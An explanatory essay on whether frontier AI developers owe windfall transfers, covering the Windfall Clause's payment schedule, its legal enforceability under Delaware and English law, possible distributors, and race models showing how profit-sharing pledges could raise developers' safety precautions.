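# Sharing the Windfall from AI: Profit-Sharing Pledges and Global Benefit Funds as Duties of Frontier Developers

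## What a windfall transfer is and why developers might owe one

A windfall transfer is a payment of part of an exceptional gain to people who have no ordinary claim on it as owners, lenders or staff. In artificial intelligence (AI), the payer would be a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Philosophers, lawyers and some developers have proposed ways of making such payments because they think a handful of companies could end up with a very large share of what AI earns. Some proposals are promises that one company could make alone, while others would need a treaty.

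O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, use "windfall" to mean annual pre-tax profits of about 1% or more of gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. They thought such profits unlikely but not implausible, and they found no company in history that had earned them.

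### What there is to share

World output is a little over $120 trillion a year, so a windfall in this sense begins at about $1.2 trillion of annual profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, much of it from advertising. That is between 0.1% and 0.2% of world output, and Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI are much further off. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and recorded a net loss of $104 billion. The loss is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares, and as the company's value rose it had to record the notes' rising value as a cost. *Anthropic’s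 S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year to that charge. (An S-1 is the form a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public.) The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same half-year. He also cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which comes to a little under $2 billion. Even if all of that quarter's revenue had been profit, and Anthropic had earned the same amount every quarter for a year, the total would have been about 0.06% of world output.

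OpenAI still spends more than it earns, and investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for earnings they expect later. OpenAI's most recent reported valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. On 3 December, the French market site ABC Bourse put its value at nearly $2.2 trillion (*Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026), while the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 put it at $1.57 trillion (*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026). The share prices they reported differ by less than 3%, so the gap must come from how many shares each outlet counted. The higher figure fits the share count behind the $1.5 trillion listing valuation, so it is the better one to compare with that valuation.

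### Four routes for the money

A developer could pay out a share of its profit. This is the easiest arrangement for the company, which pays only when it can afford to, but Anthropic's accounts show how much the payment would depend on how profit is defined. A share of revenue is harder to dispute and is due from the first sale, but it also takes money from a company that is still running at a loss, as OpenAI is.

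A developer can also give equity, meaning shares in the company. The recipient then owns part of the business and gains if it grows, even before it makes a profit. The size of a transfer depends heavily on which of these forms it takes. For Anthropic, one per cent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is $332 million, while one per cent of its shares at the listing price is $15 billion. One per cent of its net profit is nothing, because it made none. But shares can fall in value, and the recipient must sell them or wait for dividends before having any money to spend.

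The fourth route is a tax, which does not depend on the company's goodwill. A government sets the rate and collects the money, which then belongs to that government. This ownership matters a good deal in deciding who is owed what.

### Grounds for calling it a duty

Charity is optional, so the giver can choose the cause and the amount, and can stop without wronging anyone. Calling a windfall transfer a duty means claiming that somebody outside the company could fairly complain if the company never paid.

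If developers have a duty to share a windfall, it has to come from something other than their corporate form, even when that form includes a public purpose. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit, and adds that the company must also balance the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects. Directors can weigh all these interests without paying anyone. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum holding, and not members of the public, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

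Arguments for a windfall transfer usually start from the common good principle, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, AI that far exceeds human abilities should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe, the lead author of the Oxford report, presented the work as a way to serve that principle and gave reasons to doubt that markets would do so unaided. AI may devalue human labour, including the low-wage factory work through which several poor countries have grown richer. The industry may also end up with a few sellers who can charge more than competition would allow, which moves money from customers to shareholders. O'Keefe cautioned that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted mass unemployment from new machines.

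A company can reply that it honours the principle by selling a good product. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, humanity will receive its share through cheaper and better services, without any transfer. But Nordhaus's estimate was an average across an economy in which rivals mostly caught up, and the worry about AI is that they might not. A deeper problem is that the principle doesn't specify who owes this duty, so one can accept that AI should benefit everyone and still think that governments are responsible for making sure it does.

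In the same book, Bostrom also argued that whoever builds superintelligence puts everybody on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everybody get part of the gain. Anthropic accepts the premise. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) quotes its warning to investors that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". Investors can decide whether the likely return is worth that risk, but people who hold no shares, such as a farmer in Malawi, run the same risk without a claim on the profits.

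Money is an awkward answer to this complaint because a fund financed by profits pays out only if AI goes well enough to produce them, so people harmed in the bad outcomes collect nothing. If the danger is existential, the plain duty is to stop creating it, and a payment might even come to serve as a licence to carry on. Defenders can reply that a stake in the good outcomes is still worth something to a person exposed to the bad ones, which seems right. Developers would then owe compensation on top of safety work, and paying it would not excuse them for doing less of that work.

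Developers may also owe a transfer because of how they make their models. A language model learns by predicting text drawn from a large part of what people have ever written down, such as books, encyclopaedia entries, forum arguments and computer code. Few of the writers expected this use of their work, and few received anything for it. If the models are therefore a joint product, the profits should be shared too. An advantage of this argument is that it applies to AI companies in particular rather than to every rich company.

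It is much less clear who is owed the debt. Authors with a copyright claim hold it as individuals, and a payment to the world at large does not settle it. If the debt is proportional to the text each person supplied, most of the money goes to people who write a great deal online, and people who have written nothing, including many of the world's poorest, get none. People have also always learned from other people's books without owing the authors a share of their later earnings, so anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why doing the same thing at enormous scale creates a debt.

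Luck is another reason developers might owe a windfall transfer. The company that first builds a much more capable model may beat its nearest rival by a few months, using methods that publicly funded researchers worked out over decades. If that company then takes most of the profit, much of its reward reflects timing. O'Keefe and colleagues list features that could concentrate profit in this way, including economies of scale, network effects and a model's ability to apply what it learns in one field to another.

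Investors will answer that they also bore the risk of bad luck. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed, and nobody had offered to refund the money if the company failed. They will argue that fewer people will fund the next attempt if a levy takes part of every large gain and leaves investors with their losses. This objection is strong against a levy on ordinary profits but much weaker against one that starts at $1.2 trillion, since hardly anyone bases a decision to invest on the prospect of a second trillion dollars.

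One objection to all these grounds is that companies already share their gains through tax. Legislatures set the rate, and voters have some say in how the money is spent, more than they would have over a fund designed by a company's directors. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that levies them, and that governments tend to do less good with a dollar than the best charities do. The first point is hard to dispute. If American companies earn the windfall, the American treasury will get most of the tax, and nobody in Malawi votes on how to spend it. The second is weaker because it compares government spending in general with the best charities, and a corporate fund might do far less good than they do. Ordinary taxation, at adequate rates, probably covers much of what developers owe to people in their own country, but little of what they owe to everyone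 else.

### Paying for restraint

A transfer might also buy restraint, meaning that an actor holds back from AI development it could otherwise pursue. Several of the proposals aim at restraint, and one might want it from two quite different actors.

Developers racing one another may each want to go more slowly or spend more on safety, but fear that a rival will then get ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. If all the developers held a claim on the winner's profits, each would lose less by coming second and gain less by cutting corners to come first. O'Keefe hoped for a similar effect between countries, where a promise to share could credibly signal that there is more to gain from cooperating than from racing.

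The other actor is a state that has no frontier AI and is considering building it. The states that host frontier developers, today chiefly the United States and China, could offer it a share of the gains if it abstains. To work as an incentive, the payment has to go to that state's government or, in the race, to rival companies. Money sent to the world's poorest households might discharge a duty without giving the government or the companies any reason to hold back.

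The model for paying states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, members with nuclear technology agree to help the others use it for peaceful purposes such as electricity and medicine, and all members, including these five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty does not specify how much money the benefits should be worth, and many of the other members have complained for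 decades that the five are not disarming. An AI version would offer a share of the gains from AI, or access to the technology, instead of help with reactors.

### Three tests

Years may pass between the promise of a transfer and its payment. A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when payment falls due. A windfall promise is unusually hard to make credible because it costs a company almost nothing to make and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars to keep. The company may also have different leaders by then.

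A promise is enforceable if another party has a legal right to claim payment and can turn to a court or government that the company cannot ignore. When a questioner in 2019 asked how anyone would hold a company to its word once AI had made it enormously powerful, O'Keefe called this an outstanding problem. The most concrete suggestion was to set the contract up in a country with good rule of law and enough police to enforce it. O'Keefe also thought that insiders might arrange to keep the benefits for themselves before shareholders saw any, leaving little profit for the promise to apply to. A promise can be credible or enforceable without being both. Founders who give out of conviction may be credible even though nobody could sue them, and a good contract can bind a company that would rather not pay.

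Finally, the sum must be large enough to persuade an actor to hold back, which means outweighing what that actor believes it gives up by doing so. For a developer, this is roughly the extra profit it expects from winning. For a state, it includes military security, which perhaps no amount of money can replace. A sum that is huge by the standards of philanthropy can still fall far short. One per cent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion in early December 2026, or less than $3 for each person alive.

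## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract, signed long before any windfall, in which a company promises to donate a rising share of its profits if they become extreme. The phrase comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had liked the idea for some time but hadn't acted on it, because they doubted that directors could lawfully give away so much of shareholders' money. O'Keefe researched the legal question as an FHI intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could. The 2020 report grew out of that research.

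### Parties and trigger

The signatory is the company that makes the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues say a nation, a university or a group of researchers might also sign, but they wrote mainly about private companies, which lead AI development. The other party is the distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Because the distributor is a party to the contract, it can sue if the signatory does not pay.

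The amount a signatory owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit divided by that year's gross world product. The profit figure comes from the company's consolidated accounts, which combine the parent and its subsidiaries, and a body such as the World Bank supplies the figure for world output. The clause uses a ratio because a trillion dollars of profit would matter less in a much larger economy, which AI might create.

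### How much a signatory would owe

The windfall function is the schedule that sets how much a company owes based on this ratio. The table below shows the illustrative function from O'Keefe and colleagues, with an added dollar column that assumes world output of $120 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on the profit inside the bracket | The bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
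| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | above $12 trillion |

The rates are marginal, as in most income taxes, so each applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. A company that earns one dollar over $1.2 trillion owes 20 cents of that dollar, and a signatory always keeps at least half of any further profit, before tax. If the rate applied to a company's whole profit, that one dollar would raise the bill from $12 billion (1% of profit) to $240 billion (20%). The company would then do better to hold its profit below $1.2 trillion unless it could earn nearly $1.5 trillion.

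A company whose profit equals 0.5% of world output, or $600 billion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion (0.1% of world output) and 1% of the remaining $480 billion. That is $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its profit.

If the company's profit equals 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, it owes 1% of the profit in the second bracket (0.9% of world output) and 20% of the profit in the third (1% of world output). These amounts are 0.009% and 0.2% of world output, so the company pays 0.209% in total. That is about $251 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit.

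If its profit is 15% of world output, or $18 trillion, the company owes the same 0.009% from the second bracket, 1.8% from the third (20% of 9%) and 2.5% from the top one (50% of 5%). The total is 4.309% of world output, about $5.2 trillion, or 29% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company earning this much. Even with a profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to half of world output to enter the top bracket.

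*The Windfall Clause* bases its rates on what companies already pay. One per cent is roughly what a typical company among the 500 largest in America gives to charity, and 20% is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. The 1% bracket also prepares both sides for larger payments. A company that has paid small sums for several years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding, and the distributor will have had time to learn its job.

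### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet would owe

If all three companies had signed, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing in 2026, because payments start only when annual profit exceeds $120 billion and neither company is close to that.

Alphabet would owe about $400 million for 2025, which is 1% of the amount by which its profit exceeded the threshold. Its pre-tax profit was roughly $160 billion, about $40 billion over. The function counts all of a company's profit, including what Alphabet earns from advertising. The $400 million is less than Google once intended to give. When it filed to sell shares in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and 1% of Alphabet's 2025 profit would be about $1.6 billion. In 2018 no technology company would have owed anything. Apple, the most profitable of them, earned about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi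 Aramco was the only company of any kind above the 0.1% threshold.

A distributor would also have to check the developers' profit figures. Anthropic's stock-market filings are public, but OpenAI has no public filing of its own, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The distributor would therefore need a contractual right to see OpenAI's books.

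Profit also depends on how much a company chooses to spend. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in computing contracts signed by Anthropic, including optional amounts, and lists $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. A company can spend on this scale for good commercial reasons and still delay its first payment by years. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a trigger tied to market value might work better, since a company has little reason to push down its own share price. But a company could then owe money before it had made a profit. Anthropic could be in this position in 2026, with a net loss and a market value of well over a trillion dollars. It could pay in new shares instead of cash, an option that O'Keefe and colleagues list as worth studying.

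### Why signing early is cheap

When a company signs the promise, the cost is the eventual payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it, then discounted because the payment lies far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated this for a hypothetical company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about $488 billion a year. They gave the company a 1% chance of earning that much, assumed it would then pay the same amount every year forever, and discounted future payments at 10% a year. On these assumptions, the promise cost $649 million in 2019.

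They compared this with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, the most of any company that year. They discounted future payments by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives a cost of about $1.1 billion. Either figure is small for a large technology company, especially since it covers all future payments and Gilead's covers a single year.

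In return, the company would benefit at once. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to win goodwill from customers, recruit researchers who care about ethics more easily, and face less risk that a government would seize or heavily tax its business. They give a precedent for the last motive. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

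Signing gets more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. For a company with a one-in-ten chance of earning 2% of today's world output every year from 2036 onwards, the promise would cost about $106 billion today, discounted in the usual way at the same 10% rate. That is roughly 5% of Anthropic's market value in early December 2026, on the higher estimate. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive and noted that a company should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. The companies most willing to sign may therefore be those least likely to have to pay.

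### Whether directors may sign

More large American companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state, so O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware law. It allows companies to give to charity but requires directors to act in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and rationally believed it would serve the company. Courts generally uphold donations because goodwill counts as a benefit to the company.

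Delaware courts also expect a gift to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the share of income that a company can deduct for charitable giving, which was 10% when the report appeared. The report identifies only one Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*. The court approved a settlement that included company donations to a museum, although one side valued the gift at 15% to 17% of the company's net income. O'Keefe said in the interview that the museum bore a director's name and more or less housed that director's personal art collection.

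A windfall payment could go well past 10% of income, as the example at 15% of world output shows. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it, as it would with share options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight that is an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but granting the options was probably sensible in 2005.

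The Windfall Clause report calculates that shareholders who object would also have only about three years from the signing to sue, and that later payments would not restart that period. Even a shareholder with a good case might fail to stop the payments, because the distributor would by then have a contractual right to them, and Delaware courts are very reluctant to take such rights from an innocent party.

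I find this convincing for a company of 2020.

But the argument depends on a low expected cost, so it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. Directors who sign away 5% of a company's value need a better account of what the company gets in return. Anthropic's directors could justify the pledge more easily than most, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

Chinese law seemed more favorable to the Clause. Article 5 of China's Company Law then directed companies to observe business ethics and "bear social responsibilities". O'Keefe and colleagues described this as an unenforceable aspiration, but added that the national Charity Law gives tax deductions for corporate donations and that some local governments reward donors. They had no expertise in Chinese law and called their reading preliminary. Chinese law may not even govern Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which incorporated in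 the Cayman Islands. O'Keefe thought a version of the business judgment rule probably applied there too.

### Where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. In the first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants wherever the evidence showed the largest gain in welfare. To guard against corruption, the fund would recruit its managers from several countries, require more than one of them to approve each grant, and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. It would also give an outside party the right to monitor and sue the managers. In America, usually only a state's attorney general can sue over the misuse of a charity's money, and attorneys general have little incentive to.

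The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later generations. O'Keefe suggested in the interview that one trust for each 100,000 people, or about 80,000 trusts, would be easier to manage than a single trust. If one company earned 2% of world output, its payment would be about $30 a year for each person. The trust might also offer to buy the company or some of its assets, so that part of the money went back to shareholders. According to the paper, this would make the trust more attractive to a signatory.

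The AI for Good Fund would pay for teams, called pods, to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would sit on a body that funds and supervises the teams. A signatory could contribute its own AI systems in place of cash if a team asked for them. Someone would then have to price those systems, and the company would want a high price because it would reduce the cash it owed.

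The expert fund would probably do the most good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found malaria prevention and deworming more cost-effective than handing out cash. The trust is easier to defend to people who don't want a panel of experts deciding what is good for them. None of the three, as sketched, pays governments or rival developers directly, so they offer little to one deciding whether to hold back.

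### Ways out of paying

A signatory could try to book its profits in a subsidiary or sister company that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and count the profits of the whole group. Relocating would not release a company from the pledge either, at least in principle. Companies save tax by moving their headquarters or leaving profits abroad because tax depends on where they earn money and whether they bring it home, but a contract can cover profits earned anywhere. Moving might still make the money harder to collect, so O'Keefe and colleagues advise choosing courts with broad jurisdiction.

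The company also could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first. The law allows dividends only out of a surplus, and a company must subtract its debts, including what it owes the distributor, when calculating that surplus.

Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is a more serious threat. According to the proposal, such a sale would be bad business. If an AI business is worth $3 trillion to its owner, the owner should refuse any lower price, and a sale at $3 trillion would count as profit and trigger the payment. But this assumes that the seller gets full value in a form that shows up in its accounts. A majority shareholder who privately expects one division to become enormously profitable could have the company sell it cheaply to a buyer that has not signed, take payment in the buyer's shares and hand those shares to the company's own shareholders. The shareholders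 would keep the windfall, and the company's accounts would show a modest sale.

A levy is unlikely to weaken the incentive to innovate much at this level of profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues also argue. With American corporate tax at 21%, a company in the 20% bracket would still keep about 60 cents of each additional dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some loss of incentive might be acceptable, since the public pays for much of the underlying research and bears much of the risk.

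They take more seriously the worry that investors would move their money to companies that had not signed, giving less public-spirited developers an advantage. They tentatively suggest giving the distributor shares and letting the company raise new money by issuing other shares with first claim on the windfall. This protects new investors at the distributor's expense, because the more of these shares a company issues, the less is left to give away. They concede that if bad incentives turn out to be unavoidable, the project may not be worth pursuing.

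A company that owes windfall payments could also afford to bribe officials or outspend the distributor in court. The Windfall Clause report suggests requiring the signatory to pay the distributor's legal fees and to share any AI that would help the signatory in litigation. The report acknowledges that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

### What a court would do about a breach

O'Keefe and colleagues devoted much of their legal argument to whether shareholders could block a payment, and less to how a distributor could force one. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, examines enforcement under English law. English law matters because Google DeepMind is an English company and because businesses around the world often choose it for their international contracts. The analysis finds few obstacles to signing, since English courts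 rarely second-guess directors. The greatest risk it identifies is that a distributor would lack an adequate remedy for breach, which could make the agreement practically unenforceable.

If a developer has already earned a windfall and refuses to pay, a court can work out what it owes from its accounts. That is harder if the developer breaks the agreement earlier, for instance by selling a promising system before it has earned much.

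Damages in English contract law aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. Courts generally value the loss at the date of the breach, and they compensate only for losses that both sides could have expected when they signed. When a loss depends on something that might never have happened, courts estimate the chance that it would have, and they award nothing if they regard that chance as "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that one company was on course to earn more than 1% of world output, probably without access to the company's technical records.

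A developer could therefore find it cheaper to break the promise than to keep it. Suppose the promise is worth $100 billion to the distributor, but a sceptical judge thinks a windfall is only a tenth as likely as it really is. The judge would award $10 billion in damages. If the distributor has an even chance of winning, the developer can expect the breach to cost it $5 billion plus legal fees.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order that the developer do what it promised. English courts refuse such an order when they think damages would be enough, as they may well think for a promise to pay money. They also refuse when the promise was a pure gift, or when the order would force the developer to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A developer that sells its technology to an honest buyer therefore breaks the agreement and also makes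 the order unavailable. However, courts disregard a sham buyer set up to avoid the obligation.

The parties might agree in advance on the sum due on breach, so that a judge would not have to estimate the loss. But English courts strike out such a term as a penalty if the burden on the party in breach is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in the contract. A distributor that gave little for the promise, and might have received nothing even if the developer had kept it, would struggle to justify a claim for billions. It could argue that courts usually trust well-advised parties of similar bargaining power to judge their own interests. If the court still struck out the term, the distributor could claim only ordinary damages.

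### Proposed repairs

One fix is to state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect, so that the developer cannot later call it remote speculation. But a court might also strike out this statement as a penalty, because it would expose the developer to enormous damages. Another fix is to let a panel of experts set the damages, since courts rarely overturn a decision that both parties agreed to leave to experts. But the developer would want sceptics on the panel, and even well-informed experts disagree widely about the future of AI.

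The rule against enforcing promises of gifts is easier to avoid. The distributor can give something in return, such as a small payment or help with the company's other donations, and English courts will not ask whether the exchange was fair. The contract can also name specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise, as the main remedy. Judges guard their discretion over such orders and would probably not feel bound by the term, but it might discourage a breach.

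The most promising fix is for the company to pledge a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. A court is then more likely to order the company to issue them, because damages are a poor substitute for something unique. In an English company, shareholders with 75% of the votes would normally have to waive the existing shareholders' right to be offered new shares first. This would be easy for DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of it. Shares do not solve the problem of a cheap sale, though, since a company that has sold its best technology for too little may not be worth much.

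Drafters also need to guard against evasions they have not foreseen. American contract law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues relied on it. English courts rarely imply such a duty and have often read even written ones narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, including both general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular acts. For example, the agreement might require a developer to give a day's notice before exchanging rights in its technology for shares, which would give the distributor just enough time to ask a court to stop the transfer.

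The same analysis raises a problem with competition law. If several developers sign and encourage one another to do so, the British competition authority might treat this as coordination between rivals and declare the agreements void. A developer facing an enormous bill might welcome the ruling, since it could pay the fine and escape its pledge. The analysis considers this unlikely but advises signatories not to publicise their status prominently. That advice conflicts with the case for signing, because a company can hardly win goodwill from a promise it keeps quiet about.

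English developers could, and according to the analysis should, compare other countries' laws before choosing one to govern the contract. But the rules on damages are broadly similar across common-law countries, including the United States, so a change of law may not help much. These are a student's conclusions, and no court has tested them. They still show a real gap in the 2020 proposal, because a developer that wants to escape the contract has most to gain by acting before the windfall arrives, when the distributor's claim is weakest.

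### Has anyone signed?

No developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause by December 2026. AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. Forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. The closest any developer had come by 2020 was OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which O'Keefe, then an OpenAI employee, described as similar to the clause in many ways.

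## Whether sharing the winnings slows a race between developers

Most mathematical models of AI races suggest that developers would cut fewer corners on safety if they had a claim on one another's profits. Whether a pledge to charity would have the same effect depends largely on what developers think a donation is worth.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

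A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader chooses a higher safety level than that, the runner-up will overtake. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can choose full safety. The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead (Δ) is larger or enmity (e) is lower.

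Extra teams usually add to the danger, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Both take full precautions if neither knows any capability, even its own, but if each knows both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 23%.

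### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. Before the race, the firms agree that the winner will donate a share, τ, of the prize to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner keeps the pledge, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

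They also assume that a firm gets some satisfaction from the donation, whoever makes it. If the winner donated the whole prize, each firm would value the result at 1 − d, where d is the "donation enmity". The payoffs are then:

- for the winner, (1 − τd)s
- for a loser, [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s

The winner gives up some profit, and a loser gains if it would rather see the money donated than kept by a rival. The firms behave as they would in the original race with enmity lowered to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The leader's safety level is the gap, Δ, divided by this lower enmity and capped at 1.

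For example, suppose two firms have a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose both firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, so d is 0.2. If they pledge half the prize, enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 72%.

| Share of the prize donated | Leader's safety level | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
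|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms do better with a pledge because, although the winner must share the prize, they will probably live to enjoy it. Without a pledge, they will probably destroy it. The leader's best pledge is the smallest one that brings full safety.

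The pledge that works in this example, 65% of profits, is much larger than the Windfall Clause would require, since the top rate in its 2020 schedule is 50%. Under that schedule, safety would rise only to 44% if the winner's profits were 2% of world output, and to 53% if they were 15%.

### Which firms would join, and whether they would stay

Before anyone knows who is ahead, a firm can compare its expected payoff with and without a pledge. If the winner will donate everything, nobody has a reason to cut corners, and every firm gets 1 − d. In the two-firm race with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the expected payoff without a pledge is 0.58, so firms gain from joining if d is below 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the expected payoff without a pledge falls to 0.33. Firms gain from joining if d is below 0.67, so they could gain even if they liked the donation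 less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised enmity or made capability matter less. Firms join more readily in dangerous races because they expect less without a pledge.

Firms might still want to leave the pledge once they learn who is ahead. In the worked example, the leader would stay because a 65% pledge more than doubles its payoff. More generally, if the leader's safety level without a pledge is s < 1, some pledge brings full safety and leaves the leader better off whenever d is below 1/(1 + s). This limit is at least 0.5 and is often higher than the limit for joining at the start. Bova and colleagues conclude that an early pledge is credible because firms rarely have a reason to withdraw mid-race.

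The payoffs don't fully support this. A leader that is far enough ahead will take full precautions anyway, so it would pay for a pledge and gain nothing from it. In the two-firm race above, which Bova and colleagues treat as typical, the leader is in this position 56% of the time. The comparison also leaves out what happens when payment falls due. By then, the winner has built a safe AI and already benefited from everyone's caution, so it would do better to keep the money.

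### Paying the public and paying rivals

Donations slow the race in this model only because the losing firm values them. If donations are worth nothing to either firm, d is 1, enmity stays at e, and even a very large pledge leaves safety at 40%. The pledge gives the winner less to gain from the race but also less to lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel out.

Companies probably value a donated dollar at less than 80 cents, since otherwise they would presumably give away more than the usual 1% of profits. If they value it at only 20 cents, a pledge of half the prize raises safety from 40% to 48% but cuts the leader's payoff from 0.40 to 0.29, and no pledge of any size would leave the leader better off.

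Paying the rival differs from donating because the rival values the money in full, and neither firm has to care about charity. Bova and colleagues did not model such a payment, but their payoffs need only a small change to include it, in which each firm values money in its own hands at 1 and money in its rival's hands at 1 − e. In the worked example, the leader then takes full precautions if the winner owes the loser a third of the prize, about half as much as it would have to donate.

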